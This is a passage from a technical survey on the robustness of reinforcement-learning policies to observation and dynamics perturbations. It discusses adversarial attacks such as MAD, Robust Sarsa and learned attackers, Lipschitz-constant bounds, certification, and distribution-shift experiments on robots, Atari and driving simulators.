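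Robust Sarsa instead uses estimates of Q to push the policy towards a low-value action. Suppose a car can go straight, drift slightly left or turn into a post, with values of 100, 99 and 0. One perturbation moves a probability of 0.3 from "straight" to "slightly left", and another moves 0.1 from "straight" to "post". MAD selects the first because it changes the policy more, even though it lowers the expected value by only 0.3. Robust Sarsa selects the second, which lowers the expected value by 10.

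The two attacks differed greatly in their effect on Walker2d, the two-legged robot. An ordinary policy earned 4,620 without an attack, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under Robust Sarsa. MAD did hardly more damage than random noise, under which the policy earned 4,480. Either the robot could cope with large changes in its actions, or MAD's search missed the largest changes. On Humanoid, the attacks were about equally harmful. The ordinary policy earned 5,271 without an attack, 1,140 under MAD and 1,036 under Robust Sarsa.

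An attack that uses value estimates can still be weak. An older method, the critic attack, searches for the observation ŝ with the lowest estimated state value V(ŝ). Zhang and colleagues point out that this is the value of being in ŝ, not the value of reacting to ŝ while in the true state s. For example, making a driver believe the road is icy lowers V(ŝ), but the driver may just slow down, which does little harm on a dry road.

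MAD and Robust Sarsa choose the perturbation for each step separately. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train an attacker whose reward is the negative of the policy's. This attacker can do less damage now to steer the policy into a state where the attacker can do more damage later. It must be able to run the policy but doesn't need access to the policy's network. The table shows the average returns of ordinary policies over 50 runs.

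| Attack | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Ant, ε = 0.15 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Critic | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| MAD | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| Learned attacker | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

The critic attack was weaker than random noise on two of the three robots. The learned attacker was the strongest on all three, and it made Ant and HalfCheetah move backwards.

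Pedley and colleagues found that the benefit of pruning also depends on the attack. On Hopper, removing 40 to 60 per cent of the weights raised the return by several hundred points under the MAD and Robust Sarsa attacks. The gains were smaller and less consistent under an attack they call value-guided. They suggest that pruning lowers the network's overall sensitivity but leaves it vulnerable to specific inputs.

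The gain under MAD fits this explanation, since MAD searches directly for large action changes. But Robust Sarsa also relies on value estimates, so the results do not separate attacks on actions from attacks on reward. The value-guided attack, which minimises V(ŝ) as the critic attack does, may have done less damage and so left less for pruning to repair.

Pruning did not always help. On Walker2d, the return under the worst attack was 19 per cent lower with one of the four pruning methods, at its best level of pruning, than with the unpruned policy. The return without an attack was also 10 per cent lower, so part of the drop came from lost skill. Pedley and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this result, because it concerns a bound for fixed weights, and in the experiments training continued between pruning steps.

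### Perturbations sized by lost reward

An ordinary robustness test fixes the error size ε and measures how much return the policy loses, but equal errors in different readings can do very different damage. In Chen and colleagues' Hopper test, where the policy earned a return of 3,548 without errors, the damage differed most between errors in the torso's angle and errors in its angular velocity. The table gives the return for each size of error.

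| Error | Height | Torso angle | Torso angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,283 | 3,581 | 3,476 |
| 0.2 | 2,169 | 3,576 | 3,396 |
| 0.3 | 1,501 | 3,469 | 1,627 |
| 0.4 | 1,094 | 3,584 | 415 |

An error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity reduced the return by 88 per cent, while the same error in its angle did no harm. L covers both errors with one number, so it cannot show which reading matters. The table also shows the risk of relying on one value of ε. Up to 0.2, the error in angular velocity reduced the return by less than 5 per cent, but at 0.4 it did more damage than the same error in any of the other 10 readings. An attack that varies the angle error from step to step might still do harm, because a constant error is not the worst case.

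Chen and colleagues therefore work backwards from an acceptable loss, β. At every state s they give each reading i its own error limit rᵢ(s). They look for the limits with the largest sum, averaged over the states the policy visits, such that no attack within the limits lowers the discounted return by more than β.

This problem is too hard to solve directly, because an attack also changes which states the policy visits. They instead use the states from runs without an attack and add a penalty, α times the KL divergence, for perturbations that change the action distribution. Approximating the policy near each true observation then gives

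rᵢ = (κ − |gᵢ|)/Mᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the expected value of the action changes with reading i, Mᵢ measures how sharply the loss and the penalty curve upwards, and κ is a constant that depends on β. Readings that strongly affect the action or its value get tight limits. For a Gaussian policy with one reading and very small perturbations, the penalty adds 2πα times the square of the local constant to M. If this term dominates M and g is negligible, doubling the local constant reduces the limit to a quarter of its size.

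The tests of the limits covered 48 combinations of three robots, four training methods and four values of the tolerance β, using the strongest of four attacks in each. The loss stayed within β in 77 per cent of the combinations and within 1.25β in 85 per cent. Some failures were large. On Walker2d, a policy with a tolerance of 40 had a loss of 128.

The KL penalty was essential. For an ordinary Hopper policy with a tolerance of 20, the loss was 2.7 with the penalty and 229 without it. The immediate effect on value predicted the total loss poorly because it did not include how changed actions lead to different states.

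A stronger attack might exceed β more often, so the limits are not a certificate. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far the loss can exceed β, but it is too loose to use. The ordinary Hopper policy has a discounted return of 269, but with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.15, their setting for that policy, the bound allows the loss to exceed β by 3.3 million even if no action is better or worse than the policy's average by more than 1.

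With a complete model of the task, one can calculate the tolerance, as *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* does for finite POMDPs. Each observation's probability may change by up to q, as long as impossible observations stay impossible and possible ones stay possible. The paper seeks the largest q that keeps the policy's loss of value within a threshold. If a camera misreads the texture of sand 10 per cent of the time, for instance, q = 0.05 allows any error rate from 5 to 15 per cent.

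Increasing q only gives the adversary more choices, so the worst-case loss never falls. The method can therefore test the midpoint of the range from 0 to 1, keep the half that contains the answer and repeat. Ten halvings locate the tolerance to within 0.001.

The hard part is finding the worst-case loss for a given q. The paper considers two kinds of adversary. The first must choose one fixed observation model, and the second can change the model depending on what has happened so far. The paper's example is a rover that measures the texture and grain size of sand before deciding whether to cross. The rover measures texture at two points in its plan, and the same misreading leads to a wrong decision at one point and a right one at the other. A fixed model has the same error rate at both points, so its errors partly cancel, but the second adversary can change the model between them and mislead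 the rover at both.

The tolerance against the flexible adversary is never larger than in the fixed case, so it is a safe estimate for that case. It is also easier to compute, because the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while the method for a fixed model may need exponential time.

This tolerance limits how often readings are wrong, whereas ε limits the size of the error. Bounding the effect of more frequent errors does not require L. If there are only two possible observations, changing their probabilities by q changes the action distribution by at most q in TV, however abrupt the policy is. The coupling bound limits the per-step deviation to 0.0011 for γ = 0.99 and a loss of 10 per cent of the maximum value, so the same limit applies to q. A calculation with the full model can show that the true tolerance is much larger.

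### Why a proved bound is still useful

The main argument for L is that a weak attack can make a fragile policy look robust. Chen and colleagues' ordinary Hopper policy had a discounted return of 269. At ε = 0.10, random noise reduced it by 1.7, the critic attack by 3.2 and MAD by 27.8, but a learned attack reduced it by 162. With only the first three attacks, they would have put the loss at 10 per cent instead of 60.

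Weak attacks can also lead to the wrong choice between policies. In the 2021 HalfCheetah tests, the ordinary policy earned a reward of 5,761 under the critic attack, and a policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty earned 3,589. Under the learned attacker, the ordinary policy earned −660 and the smoother one earned 3,028.

A proved upper bound on L covers every perturbation up to size ε, including those from attacks not yet invented. It can also be quick to compute. Multiplying the layer norms of a network takes almost no time, whereas Chen and colleagues trained each learned attacker for a million steps. If the task or the reward changes, the bound on L stays valid, but the return under attack has to be measured again.

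This argument applies only to proved bounds. If an estimate of L comes from a search over pairs of observations, a better search may find a larger value, just as a better attack may find a larger loss. Proved bounds, however, are too loose to guarantee much at the perturbation sizes in most experiments.

Attacks and certificates are most informative together, because the worst-case return lies between the certified return and the return under the strongest known attack. For the Pong network with a certification rate of 0, the worst-case return could be anywhere from −21 to 21. Zhang and colleagues trained another Pong network with convex relaxation, and all its actions were certified, so its worst-case score in the tested games was exactly 21.

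## What the constant says about distribution shift

A certificate covers observation errors up to a stated size ε, but errors can exceed ε once the policy is in use. If a dirty camera lens moves the observations only a short distance, the policy's Lipschitz constant L limits how much the policy's behaviour can change. L does not limit the harm from fitting a heavier pole or moving a car to a country where traffic keeps left.

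### Action frequencies under shifted observations

Let P be the distribution of observations in training and Q their distribution in use. Averaging π(·|o) over P gives the overall frequency of each action in training, and averaging over Q gives the frequencies in use. The total variation (TV) distance between the two sets of frequencies is at most

L · W1(P, Q),

where the Wasserstein distance W1 is the least average distance that the observations have to move, in the same norm as L.

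To prove this, take any coupling that draws o from P and o′ from Q. For any event A, such as "push left", the two frequencies differ by

E[π(A|o) − π(A|o′)] ≤ L · E[d(o, o′)].

This holds for every coupling, and W1(P, Q) is the smallest value of E[d(o, o′)] that a coupling can achieve.

With L = 2, a sensor that always reads 0.1 too high can change the frequency of "push left" by at most 0.2. If the shift is 0.5 or more, the bound is uninformative because it is at least 1, and a frequency can't change by more than 1. The actual change depends on where the observations lie. For the logistic policy, which pushes left with probability σ(8o), a shift of 0.1 raises the frequency by 0.19 if the pole is always upright. If every lean between −1 and 1 is equally common, the frequency rises by only about 0.05, because the probability of pushing left is already almost 0 or 1 at most of those observations.

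The bound is loose for rare, large errors. If one reading in ten is too high by 1 and the rest are correct, W1 is again 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. But the frequencies can change by at most 0.1, since nine readings in ten are unchanged. This second limit, the TV distance between P and Q, holds for every policy, including those with an infinite constant.

A policy can fail even when its action frequencies stay the same. Suppose the pole's lean angles are distributed symmetrically around vertical, and someone wires the angle sensor backwards. The distribution of readings does not change, so W1(P, Q) = 0 and the action frequencies cannot change, but the policy now pushes the wrong way at almost every step.

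### From frequencies to reward

We have to apply the bound separately at each true state to draw any conclusion about reward. Let P_s and Q_s be the distributions of observations that state s produces in training and in use. The action distribution at s then changes by at most L·W1(P_s, Q_s). If the sensor is wired backwards, a lean of 0.3 gives a reading of −0.3. The reading shifts by 0.6, so the bound for L = 2 is 1.2, which now reflects the failure.

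A theorem in *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) connects these changes to reward. The paper studies a platform game in which the background, lighting or colours can change while the physics and rewards stay the same. For a policy that acts only on the current image, averaging π(·|o) over the images that each state can produce gives a policy defined on the true states. This new policy produces the same distribution of states and actions as the original. A purely visual shift is therefore equivalent to a change of policy in an unchanged decision process.

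The bounds on lost reward apply here because they compare two policies in the same process. The per-step deviation δ is at most the largest L·W1(P_s, Q_s) over the states. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 per cent when L = 2 and γ = 0.99, the average distance that the observations move at each state must therefore be at most about 0.00055, the same as the earlier limit on the size of errors.

### When changed actions lead to different states

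A shift in observations changes the actions, and the changed actions take the policy to different states. A lemma by Chen and colleagues limits how far this can move the occupancy distribution, which is the share of discounted time spent in each state. If no reading is wrong by more than r, the TV distance between the occupancy distributions with and without the errors is at most

γ · L_P · L_W · r / (2(1 − γ)).

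Here L_W is the policy's Wasserstein constant, and L_P is the largest change in the next-state distribution, in L1 distance, per unit change in the action. At each state, the errors move the action by at most L_W·r on average. This changes the next-state distribution by at most L_P·L_W·r in L1, or half that in TV, and multiplying by γ/(1 − γ) adds up the effects over time.

For the steering policy, with L_W = 2, r = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.099 if L_P = 0.02. If L_P = 2, the limit is 9.9, which is too large to rule anything out. According to *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, control tasks often violate the assumption about the dynamics, partly because impacts change the state abruptly, as when a robot's foot hits the ground.

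If the policy has a finite TV constant, the coupling argument for lost reward gives a limit that doesn't need smooth dynamics. The occupancy distributions differ by at most

γδ / (1 − γ + γδ).

For L = 2 and ε = 0.005, the limit is 0.497. The machine that stops for good after one wrong action reaches this limit, since it is stopped for just under half its discounted time. The coupling bound on lost reward already includes this effect.

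Chen and colleagues use the lemma only as a reason to tune their penalty on action changes separately for each robot and training method. Across 24 combinations of robot, training method and acceptable loss, the loss exceeded the acceptable level in all of them without the penalty and in seven with it. The penalty also reduces the error limits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the changed states.

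### Changes outside the observations

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates four kinds of shift and illustrates each in a grid world with obstacles and a target. The agent may start from a different side, the obstacles may start moving, or the rewards may change. In the remaining kind, the only observation shift, the agent's view slides by one cell in each direction.

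A new starting position is the easiest of the other cases to bound. Bukharin and colleagues prove that if the environment and the policy are both smooth, the policy's value changes gradually from state to state. For rewards between 0 and 1, a version of their argument limits the change to L/(1 − γ) + L_Q per unit of distance, where L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of the action values. With L = 2, γ = 0.99 and L_Q = 1.99, starting 0.1 away from the usual position can lower the value by at most 20.2 out of 100. The guarantee fails where the environment changes abruptly, as in CartPole near the angle that ends a run, where starting at a slightly steeper angle can lose all the reward.

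When the dynamics change, L gives no bound on the loss in value. Suppose the machine wears out, so that even the right action stops it with probability 0.01 at each step. A policy that always takes the right action has L = 0, but its value still falls from 100 to about 50, even though the observation of the running machine and the policy's response to it are unchanged. Any bound on this loss must depend on the size of the change in the dynamics, as in the simulation lemma.

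A small constant may even be a disadvantage here. If a heavier pole responds less to each push, the cart has to react more strongly to the same lean. The agent observes the true lean, but a policy that barely responds to its observations makes little use of that information.

The correct action can also change while the observations stay the same. A driving policy that learned to keep right will still keep right where traffic keeps left, and a small constant makes it more consistent in this mistake. In the grid world, the penalty for hitting an obstacle originally equals the penalty for 100,000 moves, but after the rewards change it equals the penalty for ten. If a collision does not end the run, a detour of more than ten moves to avoid one obstacle is no longer worthwhile. A policy that observes only the grid cannot detect this change, whatever its constant.

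### Harmless changes that are large in the norm

Even when only the observations change, the norm may poorly reflect how much the change matters. Suppose observations are 84 by 84 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and L = 3.54 in the Euclidean norm, which is the guaranteed upper limit for a softmax policy whose network has a Lipschitz constant of 10. Total variation distance is at most 1, so the bound gives no information about images more than 1/3.54 = 0.28 apart. Brightening every pixel by 1/255, which nobody would notice, moves the image by 0.33.

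Moving the camera has a similar effect. If a white ball one pixel wide moves one pixel to the left on a black background, two pixels change by the full range of 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √2. The distance is the same if the ball moves forty pixels. A pixel norm does not measure how far objects move, much as TV does not measure how far apart two actions are.

With delayed sensors, the size of the perturbation depends on how much the observation changes during the delay. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a camera image that arrives half a second late shows every stationary object ahead 10 metres further away than it is. If the policy's constant is 0.05 per metre, its action distribution can change by up to 0.5 in total variation distance. The same delay causes no perturbation if the car is parked and the scene is stationary.

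*STA* tests this kind of error in the driving simulator CARLA. Each driving policy receives a camera image and the car's speed and planned route. An attacker can replace either the image or the speed and route data with those from ten steps earlier, up to 30 times in a run of at most 50 steps. Every reading is genuine, but the image and the other data then come from different moments. *STA* bounds the change in the action by the policy's Lipschitz constant times the change in the delayed reading, without specifying how to measure the distance between actions. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

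| Driving policy | No attack | Small changes to the readings | Delays timed by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
| SAC, another standard algorithm | 2.8 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL, trained to withstand observation errors | 2.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Policy built on a vision-language model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 62.0 |

The paper concludes that resistance to small changes in the readings does not imply resistance to delays. The policy built on a vision-language model is the clearest evidence, since small changes did not raise its collision rate. DARRL has the opposite weakness. Timing also matters, since the PPO policy crashed in only 4.0 per cent of runs when delays hit a random sensor at random moments, slightly less often than without an attack.

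### Excessive invariance

A policy can also fail by responding too little. This failure, called excessive invariance, occurs when the observation changes in a way that should change the action, but the action stays the same. L only gives an upper bound on the policy's response, so it cannot rule this out.

A small enough constant in fact guarantees it, for the same reason that some tasks need a large one. If a policy is right with probability p at one observation, its probability of being right at another, a distance d away and requiring a different action, is at most

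1 − p + L·d.

For example, suppose a car should drive on when the road is clear and brake when a distant pedestrian appears. If the pedestrian changes 20 pixels by 0.5 each, the two observations are a Euclidean distance of 2.24 apart. A policy with L = 0.1 that drives on with probability 0.95 when the road is clear will brake for the pedestrian with probability at most 0.05 + 0.224, or about 0.27.

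Now suppose the sun comes out and every pixel becomes brighter by 0.1. The new image is at a distance of 8.4 from the original, so the same policy's action distribution may change by up to 0.84. This L is too small for the policy to brake reliably for the pedestrian and too large to guarantee steady behaviour in brighter light. No other L fixes this, because the harmless change is almost four times as large as the important one in the Euclidean norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the pedestrian is the larger change in this example, since the largest change in any pixel is 0.5 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the sunlight. At dusk, however, a pedestrian might differ from the background by only 0.05, which is less than the change from sunlight.

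Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that attacks limited by a norm rarely change what an image means. In a simulated street scene, an attack that could change every pixel by up to 15/255 left the pedestrians at the crossing in place. They argue that recent defences look strong partly because such attacks are too weak. Their attack uses a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, to remove the pedestrians or make it look as if the car has already passed the crossing. It reduced rewards by more than half in various environments, even against the best defences.

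In this attack, the policy may be reacting exactly as it should to what it observes, because driving on is the right response to an image of an empty crossing. Reducing L would not help unless the policy also became more cautious at crossings that look empty. The attack does not exploit excessive invariance, where the policy sees the true image, with a pedestrian in it, and drives on anyway.

Training for invariance can cause related problems. Cherepanov and colleagues tried several methods that train a policy on altered copies of its images so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Covering patches of the image with random colours improved success on seven of the eight hardest visual changes, although large drops remained. Policies trained on moved or cropped images did not learn the game at all. The researchers attribute this to the loss of exact screen positions, which the agent needs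 to judge its distance from a cliff and time its jumps. They did not test this explanation separately, but the policy trained with coloured patches, which leave positions intact, learned normally.

### Tests with altered images

In the same game, the size of a visual change poorly predicts how much performance falls. Cherepanov and colleagues trained ordinary PPO policies, with no limit on L, under one visual setting and tested them under another. The table gives the relative fall in the share of runs that reached the goal.

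| Training | Test | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Black background | Purple background | 92.2% |
| Black background | Random noise as background | 98.9% |
| One photograph as background | A different photograph | 9.6% |
| Three photographs | A different photograph | −1.3% |
| No other characters | 27 kinds of other characters | 0.0% |
| No other shapes | Seven shapes identical to the agent | 92.0% |
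| Normal colours | All hues rotated by 180° | 98.8% |

A new photograph changes pixels across the whole background but did little harm to policies trained on photographs. Seven small shapes that looked exactly like the agent nearly always caused failure, although they change far fewer pixels. Training on three photographs instead of one removed the gap, so variety in training mattered more than the distance between the images.

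The trained policies' success rate fell from 83 per cent to an average of 11 per cent under nine filters, which included changes to brightness, contrast and colour. A policy that always presses "right" and "jump" has L = 0 and reaches the goal more often, in 59 per cent of runs under any filter. Its return is much lower, at about −5,000 compared with the trained policies' average of −652 under the filters, because the game penalises every jump.

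In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested whether training against small perturbations also protects a policy from ordinary changes to the image. Korkmaz compared ordinary Atari agents with two kinds trained for robustness. SA-DDQN uses Zhang and colleagues' penalty on action switches, and RADIAL uses calculated bounds on the action values. Ordinary agents were already fragile. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees removed 99.7 per cent of the score, measured from the game's minimum, and shifting the image by one pixel in each direction removed 98.5 per cent.

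Brightening an image by adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel, evidently on a scale of 0 to 255, made a robustly trained agent's performance collapse but hardly affected an ordinary agent's. Korkmaz suggests that the difference is due to spatial frequency. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, while brightness changes affect broad structure, and training against one may leave a policy more exposed to the other.

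The broader claim that ordinary training gives more robust agents has weaker support. In the direct comparison on BankHeist and Pong, most of the image changes were strong enough to ruin every agent, so they are weak evidence of which agent is more robust. Blurring was an exception and favoured SA-DDQN. In BankHeist, it removed 98 per cent of the ordinary agent's score but only 0.3 per cent of SA-DDQN's. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) nevertheless repeats the general conclusion that certified adversarial training limits generalisation.

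These agents choose their actions greedily, so neither training method gives them a small TV constant. The brightness result does not contradict their certificates either, because Zhang and colleagues tested their Atari agents against changes of 1/255 per pixel, and the smallest brightness change is three times larger. The results show that robustness within a norm ball need not extend beyond it. Sun and colleagues add that newer defences, which use a diffusion model to reconstruct the true image, can undo many of Korkmaz's changes. The changes that survive are usually obvious to a person.

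### Tests with altered dynamics

Bukharin and colleagues come closest to testing a smooth policy under changed dynamics. They used their smoothness penalty to train four agents to control the traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions, then changed the speed of the cars, the flow of traffic or the layout of the roads. The penalised policies kept a more stable reward than ordinary ones under each change. Across ten training runs, the best policies of each method were about equally good, and the penalty mainly improved the worst ones.

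Their theorem covers only observation noise, and they leave changed dynamics to future work. They suggest that small changes in the environment lead to situations close to familiar ones, where a smooth policy acts much as it did before. That helps if the familiar action is still right. They also describe the perturbed observations as extra training data, so the benefit may not come from smoothness alone. Random noise was a poor substitute for the worst-case perturbations. Policies trained with random noise did well when the test also added it to the observations but poorly when the cars changed speed.

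*Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* penalises the slope of the critic, the network PPO uses during training to estimate the value of each state, instead of the slope of the policy. The method also trains the policy as if each step led to the worst state within a small distance of the actual one. For deterministic dynamics, this is equivalent to training against a bounded change in the dynamics.

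On a cart-pole task with the mass and friction changed by up to 80 per cent in either direction, PPO's worst average reward at the largest changes was 223. Training on worst-case next states raised it to 333, and adding the critic penalty raised it to 357, so most of the gain came without the penalty. On the four-legged robot Ant, the full method scored 4,223 at the largest changes and PPO scored 4,005. With the original dynamics, the full method scored 6,985 and PPO scored 6,340, so the full method kept a slightly smaller share of its reward than PPO did.

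The paper also used the method to train a policy for Go2, a real four-legged robot, and this time measured the local constants of both the critic and the policy network. The critic's fell by 58 to 97 per cent and the policy network's by 7 to 28 per cent, depending on the strength of the penalty. The table compares these policies in simulation, with up to 4.5 kg added to or removed from the body and friction between 0.4 and 2.5 times its normal value. The local constant in the table is the policy network's, measured while the robot trots.

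| Critic penalty | Policy network's local constant | Bounding, normal | Bounding, largest changes | Trotting, normal | Trotting, largest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 56.7 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.00005 | 52.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| 0.0001 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.001 | 47.7 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| 0.01 | 41.1 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 11.7 |

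The smoother policy networks were not consistently more robust. Under the largest changes, PPO was the best at trotting and almost the best at bounding, although it had the steepest policy network. Some penalised policies did better than PPO under smaller changes. With a penalty of 0.001, for instance, the worst average reward for bounding under the smallest changes was 13.6, against 11.2 for PPO. The paper notes that a smoother policy network does not imply robustness to changed dynamics.

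In six tests on the real robot carrying an extra 2 or 4 kg, the policy with the weakest penalty moved more smoothly than PPO in all six but followed the commanded speed more accurately in only three.
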